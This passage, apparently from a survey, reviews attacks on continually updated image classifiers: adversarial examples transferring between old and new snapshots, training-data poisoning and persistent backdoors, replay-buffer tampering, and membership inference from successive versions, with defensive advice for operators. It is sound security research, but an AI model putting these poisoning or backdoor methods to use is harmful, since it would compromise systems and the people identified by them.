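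GDumb doesn't fit this explanation well. It trains afresh each time, so its tenth snapshot doesn't inherit weights from its first, though the runs may have started from the same initial weights. FGSM images still carried over at 0.701. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) showed in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that separately trained networks can have the same weaknesses. They made untargeted attacks on each of five such networks, allowing fairly large changes to the images, and tested them on the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the images fooled the other network. The networks' gradients were almost at right angles to one another, but in the example they plotted, the boundaries around the correct class lined up well. Similar weights may make an old attack more effective, but they aren't always necessary for it to work.

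For the second part, Kim and Lee measured steepness with the average local Lipschitz constant,

$$L_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert\nabla_x J(\theta_t,x_i,y_i)\big\rVert_2$$

which is the average length of the loss gradient over $N$ images at stage $t$. A larger value means that a small change to an image can move the loss further. They also computed the spectral norm of the Hessian for the last layer, a measure of how sharply the loss curves as that layer's weights change. Both numbers grew from stage to stage on Split-MNIST. Kim and Lee's interpretation is that the network has to draw finer boundaries as classes accumulate. Forgetting may account for some of the growth, because the gradient of the usual loss also gets longer when a classifier becomes less sure of the right answer.

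They then tested whether similarity between snapshots fully explains how well attacks carry over. Similarity is the same in both directions, so if it were the only factor, attacks should carry over equally well from the fourth snapshot to the fifth and back. With iCaRL, PGD images made on the fourth snapshot succeeded against the fifth at a rate of 0.941, while images made on the fifth succeeded against the fourth at 0.843. The other three methods had the same asymmetry, with forward rates of 0.109 to 0.127 and backward rates of 0.047 to 0.108.

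Something besides similarity evidently affects success, but it needn't be a steeper target. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler networks usually make better surrogates, because their loss surfaces vary less and the attack is less likely to settle on a quirk of one network. The fourth snapshot is simpler than the fifth by Kim and Lee's measurements, so it may produce better attacks, which would give the same asymmetry. Another possible explanation is that the fifth snapshot has nine wrong answers available for each image and the fourth has only seven. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could make attacks on the second snapshot and test the same images, from the first four digits, on the third, fourth and fifth. Because the surrogate would stay fixed, a rise in success as similarity fell would be good evidence that later versions are easier targets.

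### Attacks that aim at one old class

Liu and colleagues set a harder task for the attacker, who has only the first snapshot of a classifier that learns ten classes at a time until it knows 100. The attacker tries to make every later version assign any image to one chosen class from the first ten. A single fixed pattern of pixel changes has to work on every image, whereas Kim and Lee computed a new change for each one. In the office example, this would be a filter that makes the classifier identify anybody as Ana. The attacker has no access to the training images or later snapshots but knows the names of all 100 classes in advance, whereas an office intruder would rarely know who is going to be hired.

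Existing attacks quickly became less effective as the classifier learned new classes. On CIFAR-100, a typical recent attack kept its success rate above 20% for at most about 30 added classes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to drift. Training on new classes moves the region that the network assigns to each old class, so a pattern aimed at a class's earlier region misses the current one.

Their own method, SAE, tries to make the pattern resemble the target class in general, and to rely less on quirks of the first snapshot. For this it draws on CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text, as well as on the snapshot. It also leaves out example images that already resemble the target class, which would blur the aim. Liu and colleagues measure success over the whole life of the classifier:

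$$\mathrm{SASR}=\frac{1}{M\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\mathbb{1}\big[f_i(x_j+\delta)=y_t\big]$$

$M$ is the number of stages, $C$ is the number of test images, $\delta$ is the fixed pattern and $y_t$ is the target class. The formula counts every test image, including those the classifier would misclassify even without the pattern.

SAE averaged 50.07% on CIFAR-100 over nine learning methods and ten target classes. MI-FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM that keeps some momentum from earlier steps, averaged 21.64%, and the best of the six rival attacks averaged 32.49%. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, SAE averaged 29.71% and MI-FGSM 20.84%. Liu and colleagues report an advantage of 31.28% in their abstract, but they compare SAE with the average of all six rivals, several of which almost never succeeded. Against the best rival on each dataset, the advantage was about 18 points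 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet-100.

These averages include the first stage, when the attacker targets the same snapshot that was used to produce the pattern. Without that stage, Liu and colleagues report 35.45% for SAE. They don't name the dataset, but the figure must be an average over both datasets, which is 39.89% with the first stage included. It can't be for CIFAR-100 alone, because removing even a perfect first-stage score would leave an average of 44.5%. So after an update, the pattern caused the classifier to assign roughly one image in three to the chosen class, compared with an average of about 7% for rival attacks.

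Forgetting can protect against this attack. When the classifier had no remedy against forgetting, SAE averaged only 9.38% on CIFAR-100, about what an attack would score if it almost always worked on the first snapshot and almost never worked on the next nine. A classifier that no longer predicts "Ana" for any input can't admit a stranger under her name, but it also fails to recognize Ana herself. With PodNet, a method that tries to preserve what the old network learned, SAE averaged 85.30%. Even plain MI-FGSM reached 68.02% with PodNet on ImageNet-100, so ordinary targeted attacks can also keep working after the classifier is updated.

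The choice of target class mattered nearly as much. Averaged over five learning methods, the attack succeeded 18% of the time for "cloud" and 87% for "bicycle". The average was below 50% for five of the ten classes in Liu and colleagues' table, although their text says it exceeded 50% for every target. They attribute the low rates partly to the classifier getting worse at recognizing those classes.

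All these results come from attacks that could change each pixel by up to 32/255, an eighth of the brightness range. When that limit was halved to 16/255, the success rate for "skyscraper", one of the easier targets, fell from 77.37% to 54.15%. It is also unclear how well the method would work on faces. CLIP was trained on many images of skyscrapers and bicycles, but it probably can't match Ana's name to her appearance well enough to be useful.

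### Why the two studies differ

Liu and colleagues say they left out untargeted attacks because a large enough change misleads these classifiers anyway, so they don't dispute Kim and Lee's main finding. A pattern that fails to make the classifier answer "Ana" may still make it give another wrong name, which Kim and Lee would count as a success. Liu, Chen and colleagues saw this when they sent targeted images made on one network to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. Of these images, 57% got labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2% got labels close to the target. A team in the *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) likewise found that some of its targeted attacks typically produced a wrong label other than the target.

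The size of the change matters too, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, varied both size and aim. They made seven attacks on one undefended network and tested them on three others, using only images that all the networks had classified correctly. These are the best average success rates, in per cent:

| Attacker's aim | Change of 4/255 | Change of 16/255 |
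|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 14.3 | 71.9 |
| One chosen answer | 0.3 | 11.7 |

At a perturbation limit of 16/255, requiring the attack to produce one chosen class cut its success rate to about a sixth. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn that a large untargeted perturbation may succeed by degrading the image, without exploiting any weakness the networks share.

Liu and colleagues' rates are lower even though they allowed changes four times as large as Kim and Lee did, which should have helped their attacker. The lower rates are more likely due to the attack's aim and the need for one pattern that works on every image. Kim and Lee also scored only the final version of the classifier, on images it had classified correctly, while Liu and colleagues averaged over all stages and all images. Including the first stage raises their average, and forgetting lowers it. Neither study made a direct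 comparison, which would require running both kinds of attack on the same snapshots and images, at the same sizes, with random changes as a control.

Tests on separately trained networks are only a rough guide to how well an attack transfers between successive snapshots of one classifier. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiment, plain PGD had an average success rate of 6.2% with a perturbation limit of 16/255, counting any wrong answer as a success. Kim and Lee's PGD images, made using the first snapshot, succeeded at least 70% of the time with half that limit. The two experiments used different photographs and networks, but the gap is so wide that an old version of the same classifier is probably a much better surrogate than an unrelated network.

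Targeted attacks may not stay difficult. In 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that at most 4% of targeted images made on one network got the intended label from another. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked more than a hundred transfer attacks. At 16/255, one of them steered between 41.5% and 93.6% of images into the chosen class on seven undefended networks that the attacker had never accessed. Nobody seems to have tested that attack across class-incremental updates, but it could easily outperform SAE, which beat older attacks.

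### What this means for owners of old versions

An owner who has released or lost an old version of a classifier should assume that anyone who has it can still make the current version miss a known face or malware family. Impersonating a particular person is harder, and an update may make the attempt fail. Owners cannot rely on this, because it depends on the person, the learning method and the size of the change, and they control only the learning method. The defences tested in the two studies lowered the attacks' success rates but did not remove the threat.

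Retraining from scratch doesn't reliably stop an old attack from working. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) notes that a face recognition service can collect new photographs and train a new network after a leak, but that attacks often carry over even between networks trained on different data. Reusing the old photographs is probably worse. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) found that new starting weights or a new order of training images left the versions too similar.

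The danger also grows with each version that leaks. Ding and colleagues trained eight CIFAR-10 classifiers to differ from one another. Attacks made on one earlier version succeeded against a later one 19% of the time on average. When the attacker combined all seven earlier versions, 75.2% of attacks succeeded against the eighth. Both rates cover only attacks that had already worked on at least one earlier version, so they aren't directly comparable with Kim and Lee's. Still, an owner who leaves every month's snapshot on a poorly protected server helps an attacker more than one who leaves a single old copy there.

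An old version of the classifier can still help an attacker after its list of classes is out of date, so an owner can't count on new staff names to make January's snapshot useless. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) examined surrogates that shared only some of the victim's classes and training data. Untargeted attacks became less successful, but the drop had no simple relationship to the amount of overlap, and a modified attack removed the variation caused by the class mismatch.

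Hardening a classifier before releasing it may help an attacker later. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarially trained networks resisted direct attacks better, but attacks made on them did more damage to other networks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues saw a similar effect with a perturbation limit of 16/255. PGD images made on a hardened network fooled undefended networks 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for images made on an ordinary network. The two source networks also differed in design, so hardening may not account for the whole gap. The advantage may also depend on a large perturbation, since at 4/255, images made on a hardened network fooled an ordinary one of the same design only 5.6% of the time.

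*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that an updated classifier may misclassify an attack image that the previous version classified correctly, even if the new version is more robust on average. An owner should therefore keep the attack images from earlier security tests, including those that failed, and run them again on each new version before release. The owner should also create new attacks on every released version, and count misses and false acceptances separately. Old copies on retired door units should be wiped or given the same protection as the current version, because they could help an attacker steer the classifier's answers, and comparing two versions may also reveal something about the photographs used to train the classifier between them.

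## Experiments that tamper with the data used for updates

The attacks described so far did not change the operator's photographs or labels. An attacker who alters them breaks data integrity in the strict sense, and the harm can last longer because what the classifier learns from the altered data affects its later decisions. The attacker might be an employee who can write to the enrolment folder, a supplier of photographs or the author of training code. The experiments differ mainly in how much of the process the attacker must control. Many of them test task-incremental or domain-incremental learning, so their results are of limited use to the operator of a class-incremental system like the one on the office door.

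### How an update can damage an old class unseen

Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient $g$ of the loss on the current batch. With a step size of $\eta$, the loss on Ana's photographs changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{Ana}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{Ana}}\cdot g$$

Learning March's faces lowers the loss on Ana's photographs if the two gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposing directions. In ordinary forgetting, the rise is accidental, while a poisoner picks or alters images to cause it. The operator may not notice, because the training program reports the loss on March's batch, and computing Ana's loss requires her photographs.

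The remedies for forgetting limit the damage but don't rule it out. Suppose the poisoned images push one weight with a constant force $g_i$. EWC's penalty pulls the weight back with a force of $\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{Jan}})$, so the weight settles where the two forces balance, $g_i/(\lambda F_i)$ away from its January value. A larger $\lambda$ shortens that distance but also makes March's faces harder to learn. A replay buffer adds some correct photographs of Ana to the batch, so misclassifying her raises the training loss, but a few dozen photographs can't represent everything about how she looks.

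After a poisoned update, the same methods that reduce forgetting can also preserve the attacker's changes. At the next update, EWC penalises moving away from the current weights, including those the attacker shifted. LwF trains the new network to match the tampered network's outputs, and generative replay uses the tampered network to label its synthetic images. Any poisoned exemplars stay in the replay buffer.

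### Attackers who can only write to the data

In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) called a planted error of this kind a "false memory". They borrowed the term from psychology, where it describes people misremembering an event because of misinformation they heard afterwards. Khan and colleagues used similar words for attacks that leave the classifier unchanged, but the phrase fits much better here because the misinformation is stored in the weights.

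Umer and Polikar's attacker can add training data but has no access to the weights. The classifier learns five tasks of handwritten digits, and the attacker wants it to fail on the first. He does not change the first task's data, but adds marked images to each later task, equal to 1% of that task's training data. The mark is a rectangular frame around the digit, where he raises the black pixels from 0 to 0.03, too little for a person to see. He labels all the marked images "0". When the classifier uses generative replay, he takes the marked images from the first task, so that they compete with the synthetic images of that task.

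In the class-incremental tests with generative replay, accuracy on the first task fell from 72.9% to 8.9% when the tasks showed the digits at different rotations, and from 84.1% to 42.0% on Split MNIST. The Split MNIST drop is about as large as it could be, because half of the test images were 0s without a frame, and the classifier misread all the framed 1s. Accuracy on the other tasks changed by at most 3.2 points.

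Umer and Polikar demonstrated a backdoor, although they describe the attack as making the classifier forget the first task. Their tests don't show forgetting because, apart from the 0s, every first-task image in the attacked tests carried the frame, and they don't report how the attacked classifier performed on the same images without it. At the office, Ben could still use the door normally while the classifier identified any photograph of him with the frame as Ana. A backdoor therefore gives the attacker one chosen answer, which was the hard part for attackers who had only an old snapshot.

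Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the threat. The attacker added marked images to every later task, so the tests don't show whether the backdoor would survive an untampered update. The false label would also be conspicuous in class-incremental learning, since a batch that introduces the digits 2 and 3 should contain nothing labelled "0". *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) assumes in its proposed defence that the operator knows which classes belong in a batch, and such an operator could reject the mislabelled images automatically.

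Attackers can also do without a mark. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, tested two ways of making a classifier fail on ordinary images of an old task. In label flipping, the attacker puts real images from the first task into the data for the last two of five tasks, with wrong labels. Their own method, PACOL, uses images from the new tasks and keeps the correct labels, but slightly alters the pixels so that the images push the weights in nearly the same direction as mislabelled old images would. In its black-box form, the attacker has some images of the old task but no access to the classifier, and works out the changes on a surrogate. These are the accuracies on the first task, in per cent, for classifiers with generative replay:

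| Dataset | No tampering | PACOL, 1% | PACOL, 3% | Flipped labels, 1% | Flipped labels, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 93.3 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Split MNIST | 87.1 | 72.5 | 65.5 | 22.9 | 8.9 |
| Split SVHN (house numbers) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 61.6 | 35.5 | 20.1 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 71.9 |

The crude method did far more damage than the subtle one. In the Split tests, each task is a choice between two classes, so a classifier that had only forgotten the first task would still get about half of the images right. An accuracy of 8.9% means that the classifier had learned to give the wrong labels.

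It is striking that so few images can do this. Without replay, the attacker's images would be the only ones of the old task in the batch, so the network would learn about that task from just 1% of the data. In ordinary training on all the data at once, many more correct images would outweigh them, and Liu and Ditzler report that label flipping does significantly less damage there. Generative replay should offer some of the same protection, but perhaps real images, even mislabelled ones, affect the network more than imperfect synthetic ones do.

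The effect on other tasks varied. With 1% of labels flipped, accuracy on the second task fell from 95.8% to 89.6% on rotated digits but rose slightly on Split MNIST. At that share, neither method had much effect on Split CIFAR-10, the only one of the four datasets that doesn't show digits, which is a reason for caution about the other figures. The most worrying version of label flipping for the office is one in which the attacker adds January photographs of Ana to Chloe's enrolment folder. A check on permitted labels would let the photographs through because the label "Chloe" belongs in March's batch. Liu and Ditzler didn't test this version in a class-incremental setting.

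In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak and colleagues (2025) studied class-incremental classifiers that keep no old images. Their attacker sees the data from only one training stage, knows nothing about earlier stages and can't access the model. Applying standard image corruptions to that stage's data made the classifier worse both at recognizing old classes and at learning new ones.

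In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) mainly study the second kind of damage. They trained class-incremental classifiers on one new class per stage and tampered with one stage to spoil a later one. In the simplest attack, they labelled a whole stage of handwritten 2s as 9s. The classifier then had trouble learning the real 9s when they arrived. For the worst pair of digits, the attack reduced accuracy on the later class by 62 points. An attacker needs to know only a label that will appear later, not the model or the learning method. At the office, the door could fail to recognise Chloe because someone tampered with February's data.

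On CIFAR-10, Kluss and Bunzel replaced all the images of one class with images of the next. Forgetting of the tampered class rose under all three learning methods, reaching about 25% at worst. This is weak evidence about old classes, because the tampered class was learned from the wrong images. Both attacks alter an entire stage, which anyone who inspected the data would notice. Kluss and Bunzel leave tampering with less of the data to future work.

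### Attackers who reach the replay buffer

An operator who uses iCaRL keeps 40 photographs of Ana on disk, and an attacker may be able to alter those instead of the new enrolments. *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* (Perla, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack on class-incremental classifiers that learned CIFAR-100 in ten stages. The attacker can't query the classifier interactively and has none of its training images. He trains a surrogate on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs, and uses it to make adversarial images for the set of stored exemplars.

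Perla and colleagues tested five attacks, each with four surrogates, and measured forgetting as the average drop from a task's initial accuracy to its final accuracy. Across the twenty combinations, the drop for plain replay ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 points, with a mean of 9.0. For iCaRL it ranged from 0.5 to 6.8, with a mean of 2.7. WA, a method that corrects the last layer's bias towards new classes, had a mean of −3.0, so it showed no forgetting on average by this measure. Perla and colleagues interpret negative values as early resistance followed by later damage, but even then the choice of learning method would still matter more than the choice of attack.

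Training the surrogate on CIFAR-100 itself didn't help the attacker. The mean drop for plain replay was 7.8 points, slightly less than with unrelated photographs. Keeping Ana's photographs secret therefore wouldn't prevent this attack, but write-protecting the exemplar folder would. The drops are averaged over the ten classes of each task and then over tasks, so they don't show whether any single class collapsed.

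*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) describes an insider who controls only the program that selects stored examples for each training step, and who changes no images or labels. The number of examples per step is fixed, so if the insider selects more from some classes, the network trains less on the others and forgets them. The insider can do this while staying within limits that an auditor might set on the mix of classes. On CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 500 images, final accuracy fell from 35.2% to 20.3% with plain replay and from 44.2% to 23.3% with ER-ACE.

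Whether this case counts as a violation of data integrity depends on the definition. The attacker tampers with the training process and damages the classifier as badly as many poisoners do, but all the stored records are still correct and would match a backup. An operator who protects only the files would therefore miss the attack.

### Attackers who also have the weights

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) gave the attacker the classifier's current weights and the data for its next task, but no old data. Since the attacker can't measure the damage to old classes without images of them, he first reconstructs rough stand-ins from the weights. He then adds noise chosen so that training on the new task's images raises the loss on the stand-ins. On CIFAR-100 with EWC, forgetting was 5.2 points without tampering, 28.8 when the attacker used reconstructed images and 28.2 when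 he used real ones, so the stand-ins worked as well as the originals. Deleting old photographs for privacy doesn't stop this attack, and what the reconstructions reveal about the people in the photographs is a separate concern.

The attacker altered all of the new task's images, a tenth of all the data in the ten-task tests. He aimed at every old task at once, whereas Umer and Polikar's attacker picked one. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a cautious version that tries to preserve accuracy on the newest task, and compared both with random noise. These are the results for EWC on CIFAR-100:

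| New task's data | Change in accuracy on old tasks, points | Accuracy on newest task, % |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −5.2 | 68.3 |
| Random noise, up to 0.1 per pixel | −5.1 | 67.0 |
| Cautious attack, up to 0.1 | −9.5 | 58.8 |
| Random noise, up to 0.3 | −12.2 | 57.5 |
| Cautious attack, up to 0.3 | −24.7 | 42.2 |
| Reckless attack, up to 0.3 | −29.1 | 25.5 |

The larger attack did more damage than random noise, but it was hardly stealthy. The cautious attacker lowered accuracy on the newest task from an expected 68% to 42%, a drop that an operator would probably investigate. The attack's advantage over noise depended on the learning method. With RWALK, another method that penalises changes to important weights, random noise of up to 0.3 lowered accuracy on the old tasks by 25.5 points, while the reckless attack lowered it by only 21.6. Raising EWC's penalty reduced the damage slightly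 but made the classifier much worse overall, as expected from the balance of forces described earlier.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, showed how selective an attack can be when the attacker has everything, meaning the model and the training data for all tasks. They altered the images of the fifth and last task by up to 0.2 per pixel, aiming to damage one old task and spare the rest. The dataset was permuted MNIST, where every task has the same ten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different order. With EWC, these were the final accuracies in per cent:

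| Last task's data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 90.3 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Random noise | 86.6 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 96.9 | 96.2 |
| Attack on Task 1 | 60.1 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Attack on Task 2 | 90.5 | 56.3 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 96.2 |

Here the operator would see a classifier that had learned its newest task almost perfectly. Han and colleagues point out that an operator who has discarded the old data can check little else before release. The attack was less precise with SI, where targeting the second task also lowered accuracy on the first, third and fourth by about five points each. The Split MNIST results were too unstable to support a conclusion, and EWC's accuracy on the first task was only 43% before any attack.

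The attacks by Han and colleagues and by Abbasi and colleagues targeted methods that protect old weights with a penalty. Van de Ven and colleagues showed that such methods barely work in class-incremental learning, so a poisoner can do little further damage there. These two experiments are therefore useful as evidence of how the attacks work, but the experiments with replay are a better guide to the size of the threat to a class-incremental face classifier.

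Access to the weights may also matter less than it seems. When Liu and Ditzler ran their subtle attack on Split MNIST with 1% poison, accuracy on the first task fell to 71.9% if the attacker had the weights and to 72.5% if the attacker had only a surrogate of a different design. Keeping the weights secret helps against adversarial examples made at the time of use, but it would have barely weakened this attack.

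### Backdoors that survive later updates

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that forgetting often erases a backdoor, just as it can erase what a classifier knows about Ana. They planted three existing kinds of backdoor in the first task of Split CIFAR-10, then trained on four more tasks without further tampering. With LwF, the backdoors stopped working after two or three new tasks. Umer and Polikar's attacker avoided this by adding newly poisoned data with each task.

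Guo and colleagues then looked for neurons in which a backdoor would last. They compared 200 neurons that were important for the first task, according to the Fisher measure used in EWC, with 200 chosen at random. Over four later tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random neurons by 0.36. A backdoor in the important neurons kept working throughout, while one in the random neurons failed from the second task onwards. This is the best direct evidence that a planted error can survive in the same neurons that store what the network has legitimately learned.

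Both of their attacks require more than the ability to add photographs. In the blind version, the attacker inserts malicious code into the software that computes the training loss. The code runs at every stage, and the attacker never sees the data. In the latent version, the attacker controls the training of one task and does not interfere with anything afterwards. A firm that downloads a ready-made network and updates it on its own clean photographs would be exposed to the latent attack.

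In the main test of the latent version, they put a four-by-four patch of black pixels in the corner of 5% of the first task's images. They measured the attack success rate as the share of images with the patch that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Across six learning methods, three datasets and two network designs, the averages were close to 90%, and the lowest result was 82%. Averaged by type of learning method and network, accuracy on clean images fell by at most 5.2 points. The attack also worked when the trigger was an orange ball in a real photograph, succeeding 86% of the time with LwF and 82% with generative replay, so an attacker at a door camera might not need to control individual pixels.

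The tests used what Guo and colleagues call task-based continual learning, with two classes per task in the Split datasets. Steering an image to one of two answers is much easier than steering it to one of fifty, so the 90% result can't be assumed to hold for a class-incremental face classifier without a new experiment.

More recent work studies the pre-trained networks on which many classifiers now build. *Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2024) considers learners that adapt such a network with small trainable prompts, and warns that the danger grows when several suppliers provide the data. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) concerns backdoors that fine-tuning activates in pre-trained image encoders. If an update can activate a backdoor, testing the downloaded network only before the first update is not enough.

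### Why average accuracy hides the damage

Operators usually judge an update by its accuracy over all classes. Suppose a classifier has 100 classes with equal numbers of test images. If one class falls from 90% to 0% and the others don't change, the average falls by

$$\frac{90-0}{100}=0.9\text{ points}$$

The classifier could stop recognising one person altogether while its average accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 89.1%. A change of that size could easily be chance. When Sharshar and colleagues trained an untampered classifier on CIFAR-100 five times with plain replay, its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. In the fifty-person office, no longer recognising Ana would lower the average by 1.8 points, and a two-point improvement on everybody else would more than cancel that drop.

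The benchmarks make this problem look smaller than it is, because they have so few tasks. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the attack on the first task lowered the average over five tasks from 94.8% to 88.0%, which a careful operator would notice. The same 30-point loss in one class out of 100 would lower the average by 0.3 points. Class-incremental learning is most useful when there are many classes, which is also when the average is least informative about any one of them.

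Reporting accuracy for each class separately would reveal this sort of damage, but the operator needs test photographs of every old class, kept apart from the training data and out of the attacker's reach. The exemplars in the replay buffer are a poor substitute because the network has trained on them and will tend to recognise them even if it fails on new photographs of the same person. The attacker may also have altered them, which would make the test unreliable. Keeping a second set of everyone's photographs also conflicts with the privacy reasons for discarding old data.

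Even then, a backdoor can go undetected, because Ana's test photographs don't carry the attacker's mark. Accuracy on them may be normal while the mark still opens the door. Normal accuracy for every class is evidence that the classifier still recognizes everyone after the update. To judge whether somebody has planted a backdoor, the operator needs other evidence, such as a record of who supplied each image and who could change the training code.

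## Measurements of what an updated classifier reveals about its training data

An attacker can learn about a classifier's training data without altering an input, tampering with an update or causing a wrong answer. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier to recognise skin conditions from its patients' photographs, adds a few conditions every month and lets outside doctors use it online. A man with a photograph of his neighbour's rash could use membership inference to find out whether she was a patient, even if every diagnosis is correct and the clinic's records are intact. Anyone who claims that steering a classifier's predictions harms privacy therefore has to compare what an attacker learns by steering them with what he could learn without doing so.

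### Scoring a membership test

A membership test gives each candidate photograph a score, such as the classifier's confidence in the right diagnosis, and the attacker calls the photograph a member of the training data if its score is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, he can train his own classifiers, known as shadow models, on photographs he has collected. He knows which photographs each shadow model trained on, so he can see what scores members and non-members tend to get. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that he calls members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that he calls members.

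False positives matter a great deal because most candidates are usually not members. Suppose the man has photographs of 10,000 local people, and 100 of them (1%) were in the training data. A test with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% picks out 10 of the 100 members and, by mistake, about 10 of the 9,900 others. He is right about half the time he says "member". In general, if a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, the share of "member" verdicts that are right is

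$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Researchers often report plain accuracy instead, on a test set where half of the candidates are members and guessing scores 50%. Three invented tests show how misleading that can be:

| TPR | FPR | Accuracy, half are members | Precision, 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 55.0% | 50.3% |
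| 1% | 0.001% | 50.5% | 91.0% |

The test with the highest accuracy is almost useless to the attacker, who would do better with the least accurate one. Its accuracy is close to that of guessing, and it would find only one patient in a hundred, but nearly all of its "member" verdicts would be correct. The true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed low false positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1%, is therefore a better measure of harm to individuals than accuracy.

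A rate of 0.1% is hard to measure for a single old class. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, and 0.1% of 100 is a tenth of an image. A researcher would have to pool classes learned at the same time, or repeat the test on many networks.

### What two versions reveal together

An update gives the attacker a second classifier to question. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, work out why this helps in the simplest possible case, where the "model" is just an average. Suppose the clinic publishes the average of some blood measurement over all its patients so far, and $n$ new patients join each month. Anybody who has the published averages $\hat\mu_{t-1}$ and $\hat\mu_t$ from two consecutive months can compute the average for the latest month's patients alone:

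$$\bar X_t=t\,\hat\mu_t-(t-1)\,\hat\mu_{t-1}$$

If the average was 50.0 after eight months and 50.1 after nine, the ninth month's patients averaged 9 × 50.1 − 8 × 50.0 = 50.9.

Now suppose that 100 patients join each month, that the measurement has a standard deviation of 10, and that the neighbour's value is an unusual 100. Her presence moves the ninth month's average by about 0.5, which is half of that average's normal random variation. It moves the nine-month average by only 0.056, a sixth of its normal variation, and this fraction keeps shrinking as more patients join. She therefore becomes harder to detect for an attacker who sees only the latest release, but an attacker who kept the two releases from around the time she joined can detect her just as well years later.

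Michel and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks, treating each update as a noisy average of the gradients from the new data. The conclusion that only one pair of versions matters holds only if the record affects exactly one update, so it fails when a replay buffer reuses the record later. This reuse doesn't necessarily protect the patient, because with averages, an attacker who knows which releases included the record can add up the evidence from each.

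The gain is large in practice, at least for small updates. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models*, computed a membership score for each candidate on the versions before and after an update, and then took the difference or the ratio. They updated each classifier either on the new data alone or on all the data so far. These are the best accuracies of their simpler attacks, which use only the loss or whether the answer was right, for the smallest updates they tested. All figures are in per cent, and guessing scores 50:

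| Data | New data only, latest version | New data only, both versions | All data, latest version | All data, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 53 | 72 | 52 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53 | 68 | 59 | 63 |
| Purchase100 (shopping histories) | 51 | 58 | 51 | 55 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 50 | 63 | 50 | 58 |

A stronger score uses many shadow models to learn what is normal for each record. With this score, the attack's accuracy on FMNIST rose from 52% with one version of the classifier to 79% with two, when the update added ten images to a classifier trained on 1,000. Accuracy fell to 70% when the update had 320 images, so a larger update gives each person whose data is in it some protection.

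Updating a network on old and new data together protected the new records better than updating on new data alone when updates were small, but not always when they were large. On CIFAR-10, increasing the update from 250 new images to 8,000 lowered the attack's accuracy by 10 points for the network updated on new data alone, but by only 2 points for the one updated on all the data. At 8,000 images, the network updated on all the data was therefore more vulnerable to the attack.

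Jagielski and colleagues also varied the content of the new images. They trained a classifier to tell animals from vehicles using cats and aeroplanes, then updated it with birds and cars. Attack accuracy reached 69%, compared with 56% when the new animals and vehicles were easier for the old network to recognise, probably because unfamiliar images force the network to change more. In the unfamiliar case, one attack found 20% of the members with 98% precision, but half of the candidates were members. Those figures imply an FPR of about 0.4%, so if only 1% of candidates were members, roughly a third of the "member" verdicts would be right.

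In these experiments, the attacker already had the record and wanted to know whether it was in the data. *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who has no candidate record and tries to infer what the new data were. The attacker submits the same 100 images before and after the update and subtracts one set of probabilities from the other, which gives 1,000 differences for a classifier with ten classes. The attacker also simulates 10,000 updates on a shadow model and trains a second network to infer from such differences what each update contained.

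When the update was a single image, the attack identified its class correctly 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68% of the time on MNIST. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on either dataset. Salem and colleagues could also produce a rough copy of the image. Measured by squared error, the copy was 107.1% better than a random image of the same class on CIFAR-10, which presumably means that the random image's error was about twice as large, and 22% better on MNIST. With 100 images in the update, the attack identified the most common class only 29% of the time. Updates of one image are rare in practice, so the results are better evidence that updates leak information than of how much they leak.

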